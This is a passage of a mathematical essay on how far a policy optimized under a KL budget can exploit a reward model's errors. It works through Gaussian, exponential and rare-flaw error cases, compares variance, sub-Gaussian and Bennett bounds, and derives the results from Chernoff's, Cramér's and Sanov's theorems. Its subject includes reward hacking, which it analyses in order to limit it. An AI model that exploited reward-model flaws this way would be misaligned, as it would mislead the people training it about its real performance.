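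Multiplying the density $e^{-x^2/2}$ by $e^{\lambda x}$ gives $e^{-(x-\lambda)^2/2}$, up to a constant. So the tilted policy's errors are still normally distributed with the same spread, but their mean moves from 0 to $\lambda$. With a KL penalty $\beta$, the tilt $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$, so halving the penalty doubles the mean error.

### Exponential error

Now let the error be exponential with mean 1, which means that it exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$. Subtracting 1 centres it. The variance is 1, as in the Gaussian case. The mean of $e^{\lambda X}$ is finite only for λ below 1, where

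$$\Lambda(\lambda)=-\lambda-\log(1-\lambda),\qquad \Lambda'(\lambda)=\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

Setting the derivative equal to $a$ gives $\lambda=a/(1+a)$, and substituting this gives

$$I(a)=a-\log(1+a).$$

No elementary formula inverts this function, but one can solve $a-\log(1+a)=K$ numerically or use the Lambert function $W$, which inverts $w\mapsto we^w$:

$$a(K)=-1-W_{-1}\big(-e^{-1-K}\big).$$

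(The subscript selects the branch of $W$ with values of −1 or less.) Mishura, Ralchenko and colleagues (2024) derive this formula for finance in *Properties of the entropic risk measure EVaR in relation to selected distributions*. The "entropic value at risk" of a loss is the same infimum of $(K+\Lambda(\lambda))/\lambda$, with $K=-\log(1-\alpha)$ for a confidence level α. They write that earlier explicit calculations covered only the normal distribution, and they add the Poisson, gamma, Laplace and several other distributions.

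| KL budget $K$ (nats) | Gaussian: largest mean error | Gaussian: β | Exponential: largest mean error | Exponential: β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 3.51 | 1.29 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.25 | 10.44 | 1.10 |

At very small budgets the two curves nearly agree: 0.01 nats permits an exploitable error of 0.141 in the Gaussian case and 0.148 in the exponential case. They separate at larger budgets because large errors are much more common under the exponential distribution. An error more than 10 above the mean has a probability of about 1 in 60,000 if the error is exponential and less than 1 in $10^{23}$ if it is Gaussian, so making such errors common takes far less KL in the exponential case.

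Under a fixed KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the exponential case has $\lambda=1/\beta$, so the mean error is $1/(\beta-1)$. It equals 1 at $\beta=2$, 10 at $\beta=1.1$ and 20 at $\beta=1.05$. At $\beta=1$ or below, the penalized objective has no maximum, because each further nat of KL adds more error than the penalty subtracts. By contrast, any finite KL budget keeps the mean error finite. Raising the budget from 8 to 17 nats raises the largest mean error from about 10 to about 20.

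### A rare, large error

The third case resembles a reward model with one serious flaw. Under the reference policy, an output has error 100 with probability 0.001 and error 0 otherwise. It is easier to leave this error unshifted, so its mean starts at 0.1 and the exploited error is the rise above 0.1. Here

$$\Lambda(\lambda)=\log\big(0.999+0.001\,e^{100\lambda}\big).$$

The derivative of Λ is $100q$, where $q$ is the probability of the flawed outputs under the tilted policy. A mean error of $m$ therefore requires $q=m/100$. Solving for λ and substituting gives

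$$I(m)=q\log\frac{q}{0.001}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.999},\qquad q=\frac{m}{100}.$$

When a flaw that causes an error of 100 has probability 0.001, and the error is otherwise 0, the KL budget needed to raise the flaw's probability to $q$ is the KL divergence between two coin flips with probabilities $q$ and 0.001. About 0.5 nats is enough to raise the mean error from 0.1 to 12.75, and 2.76 nats raises it to 50. At 6.91 nats, which is $\log 1000$, the mean error reaches 100, and a larger budget can't raise it further.

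In this example, exploitation depends sharply on the KL penalty. An optimizer of $X$ has a mean error of 1.2 at $\beta=40$, 12.9 at $\beta=20$ and 95.7 at $\beta=10$. Halving the penalty from 40 to 20 raises the share of flawed outputs from about 1% to about 13%, and halving it again raises the share to about 96%.

Two simpler formulas give poor estimates here. The first, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, uses only the variance. The second, $100\sqrt{K/2}$, is the range-based limit, which follows from either Pinsker's inequality or Hoeffding's lemma.

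| KL budget (nats) | Exact rise in mean error | From the variance, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ | From the range, $100\sqrt{K/2}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.65 | 3.16 | 50 |
| 2.76 | 49.9 | 7.43 | 117.5 |
| 6.91 | 99.9 | 11.7 | 185.8 |

The variance formula is already too low at a thousandth of a nat, where it gives 0.14 and the exact rise is 0.17. It is too low by a factor of four at half a nat and by a factor of more than six at 2.76 nats. The range formula is too high, and from 2 nats upward it gives a limit of 100 or more, which rules out nothing.

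### Why the variance is too low and the range too high

The variance of $X$ under the tilted policy $P_\lambda$ explains both failures. It equals the second derivative of Λ at λ, and for a centred error its values across λ determine the whole curve.

The formula $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ holds when the variance under the tilted policy stays at its starting value, as it does for Gaussian error. For the rare error, the variance is $10{,}000\,q(1-q)$, which starts at 9.99 and rises to about 1,100 at a KL of half a nat and 2,500 at 2.76 nats, or 250 times the starting value. It grows because the flaw almost never occurs under the reference policy, and optimization immediately makes it more frequent.

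Hoeffding's lemma replaces the changing variance with its largest possible value. A quantity confined to an interval of length 100 has a variance of at most $50^2=2{,}500$ under any distribution. Kakade, in *The Moment Method; Convex Duality; and Large/Medium/Small Deviations*, proves the lemma by applying this cap to every tilted distribution and integrating twice, which gives $\Lambda(\lambda)\le 2{,}500\,\lambda^2/2$ for the centred error. For the rare error, the cap equals the actual variance only at $q=1/2$. At the start, where much of the exploitation that uses little KL happens, the cap is 250 times the actual variance.

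The variance formula can also overstate the exploitable error. Suppose the exponential error is reversed, so that its long tail is on the side where the reward model underrates outputs. The variance is still 1 at λ = 0, but it shrinks as λ grows, and 2 nats permit a mean error of only 0.95. With the same budget and variance 1, Gaussian error permits 2, a centred Poisson count 2.59, exponential error 3.51, and the rare error, scaled down to variance 1, about 12.2.

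A developer may not even know the variance. If they estimate it from 1,000 independent samples from the reference policy, there is a 37% chance that none of the samples contains the rare error. The estimated variance is then zero, and so is the estimated limit at every budget.

### Working from a ceiling on Λ

As mentioned earlier, Gourgoulias and colleagues replace a Λ that is hard to compute with a larger, simpler function $\Psi$. For every positive λ

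$$\frac{K+\Lambda(\lambda)}{\lambda}\;\le\;\frac{K+\Psi(\lambda)}{\lambda},$$

so the smallest value of the right side is also a valid limit on exploited error. Their Theorem 4 states this for all the errors whose cumulant generating functions lie below the same ceiling, so one calculation covers a whole class of errors.

**Sub-Gaussian errors.** An error is *sub-Gaussian* if, after centring, $\Lambda(\lambda)\le\sigma_B^2\lambda^2/2$ for every λ and some constant $\sigma_B$. The curve is then $\sigma_B\sqrt{2K}$. It looks like the variance formula, but $\sigma_B$ can be much larger than the standard deviation. Arbel, Marchal and Nguyen (2019), in *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables*, show that the smallest valid $\sigma_B^2$ is the maximum of $2\Lambda(\lambda)/\lambda^2$ over all λ. The variance is only the value of that ratio at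 $\lambda=0$. For a coin flip with probability μ of a 1 and otherwise 0, the smallest constant is

$$\sigma_B^2=\frac{\tfrac12-\mu}{\log\!\big(\tfrac1\mu-1\big)},$$

a result that *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) credits to a 1998 paper by Kearns and Saul. With $\mu=0.001$ and an error of size 100, $\sigma_B$ is 26.9, whereas the standard deviation is 3.16. The resulting curve permits 26.9 at half a nat and 63.2 at 2.76 nats. That is a real improvement on the range formula, though the first figure is still more than twice the exact one. This curve touches the exact curve at 6.89 nats, where the policy already produces the flaw 99.9% of the time.

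A smaller constant is enough if λ has an upper limit, as happens when the KL penalty never falls below some value. *Convex-Order Comparison under Bernstein Moment Bounds* (2026) works out the smallest constant for a coin flip when the Gaussian ceiling only has to hold over a limited range of λ. For the rare error, limiting λ to at most 0.05 (β of at least 20) lowers $\sigma_B$ to 10.3.

Even when errors are symmetric, $\sigma_B^2$ can be larger than the ordinary variance. Arbel and colleagues show that the two are equal for a fair coin flip and for symmetric beta and triangular distributions, but not always for an error that is +1 or −1 with equal probability and otherwise 0. If the nonzero errors have a total probability below one third, $\sigma_B^2$ has to be larger than the variance. A reward model that is usually right and occasionally far off in either direction has errors of this kind.

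**Sub-gamma errors.** Exponential error has no sub-Gaussian ceiling at all, because its Λ is infinite from $\lambda=1$ onward. A weaker ceiling, called *sub-gamma*, allows for this:

$$\Lambda(\lambda)\le\frac{\sigma^2\lambda^2}{2(1-c\lambda)}\quad\text{for }0<\lambda<\frac1c,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a(K)\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}+cK.$$

Mroueh proves the sub-Gaussian and sub-gamma limits for the reward of a language model, and remarks that under sub-Gaussian tails a better training algorithm can't exceed the limit. The exponential error satisfies the sub-gamma condition with $\sigma=c=1$, because the coefficient of $\lambda^k$ in $\Lambda(\lambda)$ is $1/k$, which is at most the $1/2$ in the sub-gamma bound for every $k\ge2$. The limits at 0.5, 2 and 8 nats are then 1.5, 4 and 12, fairly close to the exact values of 1.36, 3.51 and 10.44. Gourgoulias and colleagues use a looser bound for the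 same distribution, $\Lambda(\lambda)\le2\lambda^2$ for $\lambda$ up to one half, which gives limits of 2, 5 and 17.

**Bennett's ceiling.** Suppose that we know how far above its mean the error can go, say $b$, and that its variance is at most $\sigma^2$. Bennett's inequality states that for positive λ

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]\;\le\;\frac{b^2}{b^2+\sigma^2}\,e^{-\lambda\sigma^2/b}+\frac{\sigma^2}{b^2+\sigma^2}\,e^{\lambda b}.$$

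The right side is the moment generating function of an error that equals $b$ with probability $\sigma^2/(b^2+\sigma^2)$ and $-\sigma^2/b$ otherwise. For $b=99.9$ and $\sigma^2=9.99$, this error is 99.9 with probability 0.001 and −0.1 with probability 0.999, which is the rare error after centring. So no other error with the same limits on variance and maximum permits more exploitation than the rare error, at any budget. Bennett's ceiling therefore matches the exact column of the table above.

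Gourgoulias and colleagues call such limits tight in this sense. Their Theorem 13 shows that if the ceiling is the moment generating function of some error under the reference policy, then some policy within the budget reaches the limit for at least one error in the class. For other errors in the class, the limit can be far above the mean error that the budget permits. For example, cutting off a Gaussian error with standard deviation 3.16 at 99.9 above its mean changes almost nothing. A budget of half a nat then permits a mean error of about 3.16, but Bennett's ceiling gives a limit of 12.65.

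The assumption in Theorem 13 can also fail slightly for a language model. Each output has positive probability, so there may be no set of outputs with a total probability of exactly 0.001. If there are very many improbable outputs, some set will usually come close.

A version of Bennett's ceiling needs only the mean and the range, which together limit the variance. An error between 0 and 100 with mean 0.1 has a variance of at most $0.1\times99.9=9.99$. The rare error has exactly this variance, so its ceiling is unchanged. Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range, so its ceiling must also cover an error that is 0 or 100 with equal probability. Gourgoulias and colleagues compared these ceilings on a standard normal variable restricted to the interval from −1 to 1. Hoeffding's was adequate only at small divergences, while both versions of Bennett's were closer to the exact limit at large ones.

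Bennett's ceiling requires a maximum error $b$, which is hard to find for a reward model. Mroueh considers a bounded reward unrealistic because most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output has no built-in limit. A developer who uses the ceiling has to justify the value of $b$ separately, and samples from the reference policy are poor evidence for it because the largest errors are the least likely to appear in them.

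### The best comparator in generalization bounds

The rate function is also the best choice in a related problem from learning theory, as Hellström and Guedj (2023), in *Comparing Comparators in Generalization Bounds*, prove. A learning algorithm picks a hypothesis because it does well on training data, and its loss on new data is usually higher. The training loss acts as the proxy here. In place of the reference policy there is a distribution over hypotheses fixed without looking at the data, and the KL divergence measures how far the algorithm's choice departs from it. Many bounds for this problem have the form

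$$\Delta(\text{training loss},\ \text{loss on new data})\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}+\log\Upsilon_\Delta}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. The *comparator* Δ is a convex function that measures how far apart the two losses are, and $\Upsilon_\Delta$ is a correction that depends on Δ. A multiple of the plain difference is one possible comparator, and there are many others.

Hellström and Guedj assume that the cumulant generating function of the loss lies below that of a distribution with the same mean in some chosen family, such as the Gaussians with a fixed variance. Their Theorem 4 then shows that the family's rate function, which they call the *Cramér function*, is the comparator that gives the tightest bound on the average loss. If $q$ is the training loss, $p$ is the loss on new data, and $\Lambda_p$ is the cumulant generating function of the family member with mean $p$,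 then the comparator $\lambda q-\Lambda_p(\lambda)$ needs no correction for any fixed $\lambda$. The Cramér function is the largest value of this comparator over $\lambda$. The theorem doesn't exclude a better bound of another form.

They also show that for many families the Cramér function is the KL divergence between two members with different means, $p$ and $q$. For Gaussians with variance $\sigma^2$ it is $(q-p)^2/2\sigma^2$. For exponential distributions it is $q/p-1-\log(q/p)$, which becomes $a-\log(1+a)$ when $p=1$ and $q=1+a$. The Cramér function is also a KL divergence of this kind for coin flips, and in all three cases the tilted distribution stays in the family. The Laplace distribution, a two-sided exponential, is an exception because tilting changes its shape as well as its mean.

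The result is weaker for *PAC-Bayesian* bounds, which have to hold with high probability over the draw of the training data instead of on average. The best λ then depends on the training loss, which is random, so one can't fix it in advance. Hellström and Guedj's Theorem 8 shows that the Cramér function is optimal only up to a logarithmic term, extending a 2021 result by Foong and colleagues for bounded losses. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (2024) reports that for losses between 0 and 1, the coin-flip divergence usually gives tighter bounds than a fixed λ, even with the extra term, because one is unlikely to guess the best λ beforehand. The limit on exploited error needs no logarithmic term, since the budget and Λ are both fixed and one can choose λ after seeing them.

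## Why does the same function govern averages of many samples?

Harald Cramér found the rate function while working on insurance mathematics, where he wanted to know how likely it is that many claims add up to far more than expected. Here, his question involves only the reference policy $P$. If we draw $n$ outputs independently from $P$ and let $S_n$ be the sum of their errors, the average error $S_n/n$ will usually be near zero when $n$ is large, because $X$ has mean zero under $P$, but by chance it can be higher. The probability that it reaches a positive level $a$ falls off roughly as $e^{-nI(a)}$, where $I(a)$ is also the smallest KL divergence at which a policy can have mean error $a$.

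The two problems have the same answer because the tilted policy solves both, even though the second involves no optimization.

### Chernoff's bound

The upper bound on the probability takes a few lines. Fix any $\lambda\ge0$. Whenever $S_n\ge na$, the quantity $e^{\lambda(S_n-na)}$ is at least 1, and otherwise it is still positive. Its mean is therefore at least the probability that $S_n\ge na$:

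$$\Pr(S_n\ge na)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda(S_n-na)}\big]=e^{-\lambda na}\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda X}\big]^n=e^{-n(\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda))}.$$

The first equality uses independence, since the mean of a product of independent quantities is the product of their means. Every $\lambda$ gives a valid bound, and the best one makes $\lambda a-\Lambda(\lambda)$ as large as possible. That largest value is the rate function, so

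$$\Pr\!\Big(\frac{S_n}{n}\ge a\Big)\;\le\;e^{-nI(a)}.$$

This is *Chernoff's bound*, which holds for every $n$, including $n=1$ (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Hypothesis testing asymptotics I*). It is useful only if the error is light-tailed, because a heavy-tailed error has $I(a)=0$ for every $a$, which makes the bound 1.

Chernoff (1952), in *A Measure of Asymptotic Efficiency for Tests of a Hypothesis*, studied the exponent in order to compare statistical tests. He considered tests that decide between two hypotheses by checking whether a sum of $n$ observations is below a threshold. He showed that the probability of a sum of at most $na$ behaves roughly like $m^n$, where $m$ is the smallest value of the moment generating function of $X-a$. The upper tail works the same way, with $m=e^{-I(a)}$. Each test has an index $\rho$ that measures how quickly its errors become rare. For tests with indices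 $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, $n$ observations with the first are worth about $n\log\rho_1/\log\rho_2$ observations with the second.

### A fair die

We can illustrate both problems with a die, using numbers you can check by hand. Let the reference policy be a fair die and the error be the face value minus 3.5, so its mean is zero. We want to raise the average face from 3.5 to 4.5, which means $a=1$.

Take the budget problem first. The tilted die shows face $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda k}$, and its mean is 4.5 when $\lambda\approx0.371$. It shows a one 5.4% of the time and a six 34.7% of the time. Its divergence from the fair die is

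$$0.371\times4.5-\log\frac{e^{\lambda}+e^{2\lambda}+\cdots+e^{6\lambda}}{6}\;\approx\;1.670-1.492\;=\;0.178\ \text{nats}.$$

So a loaded die must diverge from a fair one by at least 0.178 nats to average 4.5, and no die within 0.178 nats of fair can average more.

If the die stays fair and we roll it $n$ times, the probability that the rolls average 4.5 or more is at most $e^{-0.178n}$, by Chernoff's bound. Each further roll multiplies this bound by about 0.837.

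| Rolls $n$ | Probability of averaging 4.5 or more | Chernoff's bound | $\frac1n\log(1/\text{probability})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.837 | 1.099 |
| 10 | 0.0390 | 0.168 | 0.324 |
| 100 | $1.5\times10^{-9}$ | $1.8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.203 |
| 1,000 | $1.1\times10^{-79}$ | $4.2\times10^{-78}$ | 0.182 |

The bound always exceeds the probability here, by a factor of 37 at 1,000 rolls. But the probability has fallen by 79 orders of magnitude, so a factor of 37 hardly changes the exponent. The exponent per roll, in the last column, approaches 0.178.

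If we ask for an average of 6 instead, all $n$ rolls must be sixes, which has probability $6^{-n}$. The rate function at 6 is $\log 6$, so the bound is exact at every $n$.

### Cramér's theorem

Cramér's theorem states that the last column always converges to the rate function:

$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log\Pr\!\Big(\frac{S_n}{n}\ge a\Big)=-I(a).$$

Half of this is Chernoff's bound. For the other half, we sample from the tilted policy instead of the reference policy to show that the probability isn't much smaller than the bound.

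Choose $\lambda$ so that the tilted policy has mean error $a$. The definition of $P_\lambda$ gives a conversion factor for each output, and multiplying the factors for $n$ independent outputs gives one for the whole sample. A sample whose errors sum to $S_n$ has probability under $P$ equal to its probability under $P_\lambda$ times

$$e^{-\lambda S_n+n\Lambda(\lambda)}=e^{-nI(a)}\,e^{-\lambda(S_n-na)}.$$

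Add this up over all samples with $S_n\ge na$, and the result is an identity:

$$\Pr(S_n\ge na)=e^{-nI(a)}\;\mathbb{E}_{P_\lambda}\!\Big[e^{-\lambda(S_n-na)}\,\mathbf 1\{S_n\ge na\}\Big].$$

(The symbol $\mathbf 1\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't.) The expectation on the right is at most 1, which proves Chernoff's bound a second time. It also can't be very small. Under the tilted policy an average of $a$ is ordinary, because $a$ is the mean. The sum $S_n$ has mean $na$ and a standard deviation proportional to $\sqrt n$, so by the central limit theorem the probability that $S_n$ lies between $na$ and $na+\sqrt n$ approaches some positive constant. On those samples the exponential is at least $e^{-\lambda\sqrt n}$. For large $n$ and some $c>0$ we therefore have

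$$\Pr(S_n\ge na)\;\ge\;c\,e^{-nI(a)-\lambda\sqrt n}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $n$ leaves $-I(a)$ plus terms that vanish as $n$ grows. This proves the theorem whenever some tilted policy has mean $a$ and finite variance. If there are finitely many possible outputs, such a policy exists for every $a$ below the largest error. At the largest error, the bound is exact, as it was for the sixes.

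Cramér made essentially this argument in *On a new limit theorem in probability theory* (1938), which Hugo Touchette translated from French in 2018. Cramér defines the tilted distribution, derives the identity above, and then applies the central limit theorem to sums drawn from the tilted distribution. He notes that his fellow actuary F. Esscher had used a similar transformation in 1932. Cramér presented the result at a conference in Geneva in 1937. According to Touchette, mathematicians consider it the first result on large deviations, in which an average misses its mean by a fixed amount however many terms it has.

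Cramér proved more than the exponent. His Theorem 6 gives the probability itself as

$$\frac{e^{-nI(a)}}{\sqrt n}\Big[b_0+\frac{b_1}{n}+\cdots\Big],\qquad b_0=\frac{1}{\lambda\sigma_\lambda\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\sigma_\lambda$ is the standard deviation of a single error under the tilted policy. The $\sqrt n$ explains the slow convergence in the table, since it adds about $(\log n)/2n$ to the exponent per roll. Strictly, this theorem leaves out dice. It requires the distribution of a single term to have a continuous part (his "Condition B"), and Touchette points out that the modern theorem about the exponent does not. For a die, the same formula for $b_0$ works with $1-e^{-\lambda}$ in place of $\lambda$, because the sums are whole numbers. The entries for 100 and 1,000 rolls come from that version.

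Cramér developed this theory because the normal approximation fails far from the mean. The central limit theorem describes sums of $n$ samples that exceed their mean by an amount of order $\sqrt n$. Insurers also need to know the probability of sums that exceed it by order $n$. Cramér showed that for these larger deviations, the logarithm of the true probability generally differs from that of the normal approximation by a constant factor.

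For the die, that factor is close to 1, and the normal approximation gives the exponent $a^2/2\sigma^2=0.171$ per roll instead of 0.178. For a rare, large error, the approximation is useless. The flaw described earlier causes an error of 100 with probability 0.001 and no error otherwise. The exponent for an average error of at least 50 is 2.76 per output, but the normal approximation gives 124.6. Using the variance to limit exploited error is the same mistake, and it gave an answer several times too low for this flaw.

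### Telling two policies apart

Since an average of $a$ is rare under $P$ and ordinary under $P_\lambda$, it can also serve as a test. Suppose someone hands us $n$ outputs, all from the reference policy or all from the tilted one, and we have to say which. The best test compares the probabilities of the sample under the two policies. The logarithm of their ratio is

$$\log\frac{P_\lambda(y_1)\cdots P_\lambda(y_n)}{P(y_1)\cdots P(y_n)}=\lambda S_n-n\Lambda(\lambda),$$

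which depends on the sample only through its total error. So the best test is to check whether the average error exceeds some threshold, and with the threshold at $a$, the probability of mistaking reference outputs for tilted ones is exactly the probability in Cramér's theorem.

More generally, for any two distributions $Q$ and $P$, if the chance of failing to recognize $Q$ is held fixed, the chance of mistaking $P$ for $Q$ can fall like $e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$ and no faster. MIT OpenCourseWare gives the rule of thumb that the number of samples needed is the logarithm of the required odds divided by the divergence. For example, mistaking a fair die for the tilted one only once in $10^{40}$ trials takes about $92.1/0.178\approx517$ rolls.

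Textbooks usually call this result Stein's lemma, perhaps wrongly. According to an account quoted in Tel Aviv University's *The least unlikely way maximizes entropy* (2015), a reviewer of Chernoff's paper thought that Charles Stein had already derived the result in a technical report. Chernoff added the reference without checking it, and Stein later denied having proved it.

### Sanov's theorem

So far we have looked only at the average of a sample. Sanov's theorem describes how often each output occurs in it. For a sample of $n$ outputs, the *empirical distribution* $\nu$ assigns to each output $y$ the fraction of the sample equal to $y$. If 100 rolls include 35 sixes, then $\nu(6)=0.35$.

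When $n$ is large, $\nu$ is usually close to $P$. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of distributions that leaves out $P$ and everything near it. The theorem gives the probability that the empirical distribution falls in $\Gamma$:

$$\Pr(\nu\in\Gamma)\approx\exp\!\Big(-n\inf_{Q\in\Gamma}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big).$$

The sign ≈ means that the logarithms of the two sides, divided by $n$, have the same limit. More exactly, the probability is asymptotically no larger than the right side, and no smaller than the same expression with the infimum taken over the interior of $\Gamma$. The interior is needed because there may be no sample that lands in $\Gamma$. For example, if $\Gamma$ requires the fraction of sixes to be exactly $1/\sqrt2$, no finite number of rolls can satisfy it.

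Dembo and Zeitouni (1991) prove this by counting in *Large Deviations and Applications* for the case where the number of possible outputs, $m$, is finite. For the die, $m=6$.

The first step is to find the probability of a single sequence. A sequence with empirical distribution $\nu$ contains the output $y$ exactly $n\nu(y)$ times, so its probability is

$$\prod_yP(y)^{n\nu(y)}=e^{-n[H(\nu)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)]},\qquad H(\nu)=-\sum_y\nu(y)\log\nu(y).$$

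$H$ is the entropy of $\nu$. The order of the outputs makes no difference, so all sequences with the same $\nu$ are equally likely.

Next we bound the number of sequences that have a given $\nu$. If we sampled from $\nu$ instead of $P$, each of these sequences would have probability $e^{-nH(\nu)}$. Their total probability can't exceed 1, so there are at most $e^{nH(\nu)}$ of them.

For a lower limit on their number, Dembo and Zeitouni show that when one samples from $\nu$, no other empirical distribution is more likely than $\nu$ itself. The probability of getting $\nu$, divided by the probability of getting some other $\nu'$, is

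$$\prod_y\frac{(n\nu'(y))!}{(n\nu(y))!}\,\nu(y)^{n\nu(y)-n\nu'(y)}\;\ge\;\prod_y n^{\,n\nu'(y)-n\nu(y)}=1,$$

where the inequality follows from $k!/l!\ge l^{\,k-l}$ and the last equality holds because both distributions sum to 1. Each of the $m$ frequencies in an empirical distribution is one of $0,\frac1n,\dots,1$, so there are at most $(n+1)^m$ empirical distributions. The most likely of them must have probability at least $(n+1)^{-m}$. So there are at least $(n+1)^{-m}e^{nH(\nu)}$ sequences with empirical distribution $\nu$.

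Multiply the number of sequences by the probability of each under $P$. The entropy cancels, and for every possible $\nu$

$$(n+1)^{-m}\,e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{empirical distribution}=\nu)\;\le\;e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\|P)}.$$

We finish the proof by summing the probabilities of the empirical distributions in $\Gamma$. There are at most $(n+1)^m$ of them, and each has probability at most $\exp(-n\inf_\Gamma\mathrm{KL})$, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, we need only one empirical distribution whose divergence is close to the infimum over the interior of $\Gamma$. Such a distribution exists once $n$ is large, because every distribution has an empirical distribution within about $1/n$ of it in each frequency. The factors of $(n+1)^m$ don't affect the exponential rate, since $\frac mn\log(n+1)$ goes to zero.

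The proof works because there are far fewer empirical distributions than sequences of outcomes. A hundred rolls of a die have $6.5\times10^{77}$ possible sequences but only about 97 million possible empirical distributions.

In *On the probability of large deviations of random magnitudes* (1957, in Russian), I. N. Sanov stated his result for empirical distribution functions, which record the share of observations at or below each number. In *Large Deviations of Empirical Probability Measures* (1974), Stone proved it for empirical probability measures and simplified the conditions. A language model outputs text rather than numbers, so the version for measures is the natural one here.

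The central calculation is much older. Touchette (2016) remarks in *Large deviation theory* that Boltzmann discovered Sanov's main theorem 80 years before Sanov did. Swart (2012) also traces the subject, in *Large Deviation Theory*, to Boltzmann's work on entropy in the 1870s and to Cramér, and dates its unified form to a 1966 definition by Varadhan.

### From Sanov back to Cramér

The average error of a sample depends only on its empirical distribution, since it is the mean of $X$ under $\nu$. An average of at least $a$ therefore means that $\nu$ belongs to the set of distributions whose mean error is at least $a$. Sanov's theorem gives the exponent:

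$$\min\big\{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P):\ \mathbb{E}_Q[X]\ge a\big\}=I(a).$$

This minimum is $I(a)$. By Kullback's inequality, every distribution with mean error at least $a$ has a divergence of at least $I(a)$, and the tilted policy attains this bound. This is the inverse of the budget problem, with the error fixed and the divergence minimized.

The step from empirical distributions to averages is a case of the *contraction principle*. If we know the exponent for each possible value of a random object, then the exponent for a value of a continuous function of that object is the smallest exponent among the object's values that produce it. Tel Aviv University's *Large deviations* (2007) uses this principle to derive Cramér's rate function from Sanov's theorem for variables between 0 and 1. A sample can have a high average in many ways, and their probabilities add up. But the number of ways grows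 only polynomially while the probabilities differ exponentially, so the most probable way determines the exponent.

Two batches of 100 rolls can both total 450, an average of 4.5, with different counts of each face. One has 5 ones, 8 twos, 12 threes, 17 fours, 23 fives and 35 sixes, which is close to the tilted die. The other has ten each of the faces from one to five, and 50 sixes. The first batch can be ordered in about 87,000 times as many ways, and with a fair die every order is equally likely, so the first batch is about 87,000 times as likely. Treated as loaded dice, the two batches have KL divergences from the fair die of about 0.179 and 0.294 nats. Multiplying the difference by 100 rolls and exponentiating gives a predicted ratio of about 100,000.

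The same function governs both problems because both minimize $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ over output distributions $Q$ with mean error $a$. If $Q$ is a policy, this divergence is the part of the KL budget it uses. The divergence is also the rate, per output, of exponential decay in the probability that a reference sample has an empirical distribution close to $Q$.

Sanov's theorem covers far more events than Cramér's, but the counting proof gives poor bounds at moderate $n$. For an average of 4.5 in 100 rolls, the counting bound is about 192 even with the slightly smaller count $(n+1)^{m-1}$, so it doesn't limit the probability. The counting bound first falls below 1 at 139 rolls. Chernoff's bound has no polynomial factor and is $1.8\times10^{-8}$ at 100 rolls.

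### What a lucky sample looks like

In the unlikely event that $n$ fair rolls average 4.5 or more, a roll picked at random from them has nearly the same distribution as the tilted die, and the approximation improves as $n$ grows. This is the *Gibbs conditioning principle*.

The 2015 notes from Tel Aviv University use Sanov's theorem to prove, for finitely many outputs, that the empirical distribution converges in probability to the tilted one, given that the average is at least $a$. Among distributions that meet this condition, any outside a small neighbourhood of the tilted one has a strictly larger divergence and is therefore exponentially less likely. In their example, a variable takes the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability. Given that the average of many draws is at least 3/7, the three values occur with frequencies close to 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. If these values are the errors of a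 reward model, a batch of reference outputs with an average error that high contains about four overrated outputs for each underrated one.

There is a second proof that uses the budget result directly and also works at finite $n$. Let $p_n$ be the probability that the average is at least $a$. Conditioning on this event multiplies the probability of every sample in it by $1/p_n$, so the conditional distribution of the whole sample has a KL divergence of exactly $\log(1/p_n)$ from the reference. Let $q_n$ be the conditional distribution of a single output. It is the same for each of the $n$ outputs by symmetry, and its mean error is at least $a$. The divergence of the whole sample is at least the sum of the $n$ single divergences, because the reference outputs are independent and any dependence between the conditioned outputs only adds to the total. So

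$$n\,\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,P)\;\le\;\log\frac1{p_n}.$$

By the KL identity, $\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,P)$ is at least $I(a)+\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,P_\lambda)$. Combining the two gives

$$I(a)+\mathrm{KL}(q_n\,\|\,P_\lambda)\;\le\;\frac1n\log\frac1{p_n}.$$

If we drop the second term on the left, we get Chernoff's bound again, this time from the limit on what a policy can do with a given budget. With that term included, the inequality also limits how far a lucky output can be from the tilted policy. The right side converges to $I(a)$ by Cramér's theorem, so this distance goes to zero. For the die, subtracting 0.178 from the last column of the earlier table shows that the distance is at most 0.146 nats for 10 rolls and 0.025 nats for 100.

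The true distance is much smaller. With 10 rolls one can count all the outcomes exactly:

| Face | Fair die | One of 10 rolls that averaged 4.5 or more | Tilted die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 10.6% | 11.4% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.5% |
| 5 | 16.7% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 37.2% | 34.7% |

The distribution in the middle column is within 0.007 nats of the tilted die. It puts slightly more weight on high faces, with a mean of 4.66, because a batch that passes the threshold usually exceeds it by some margin.

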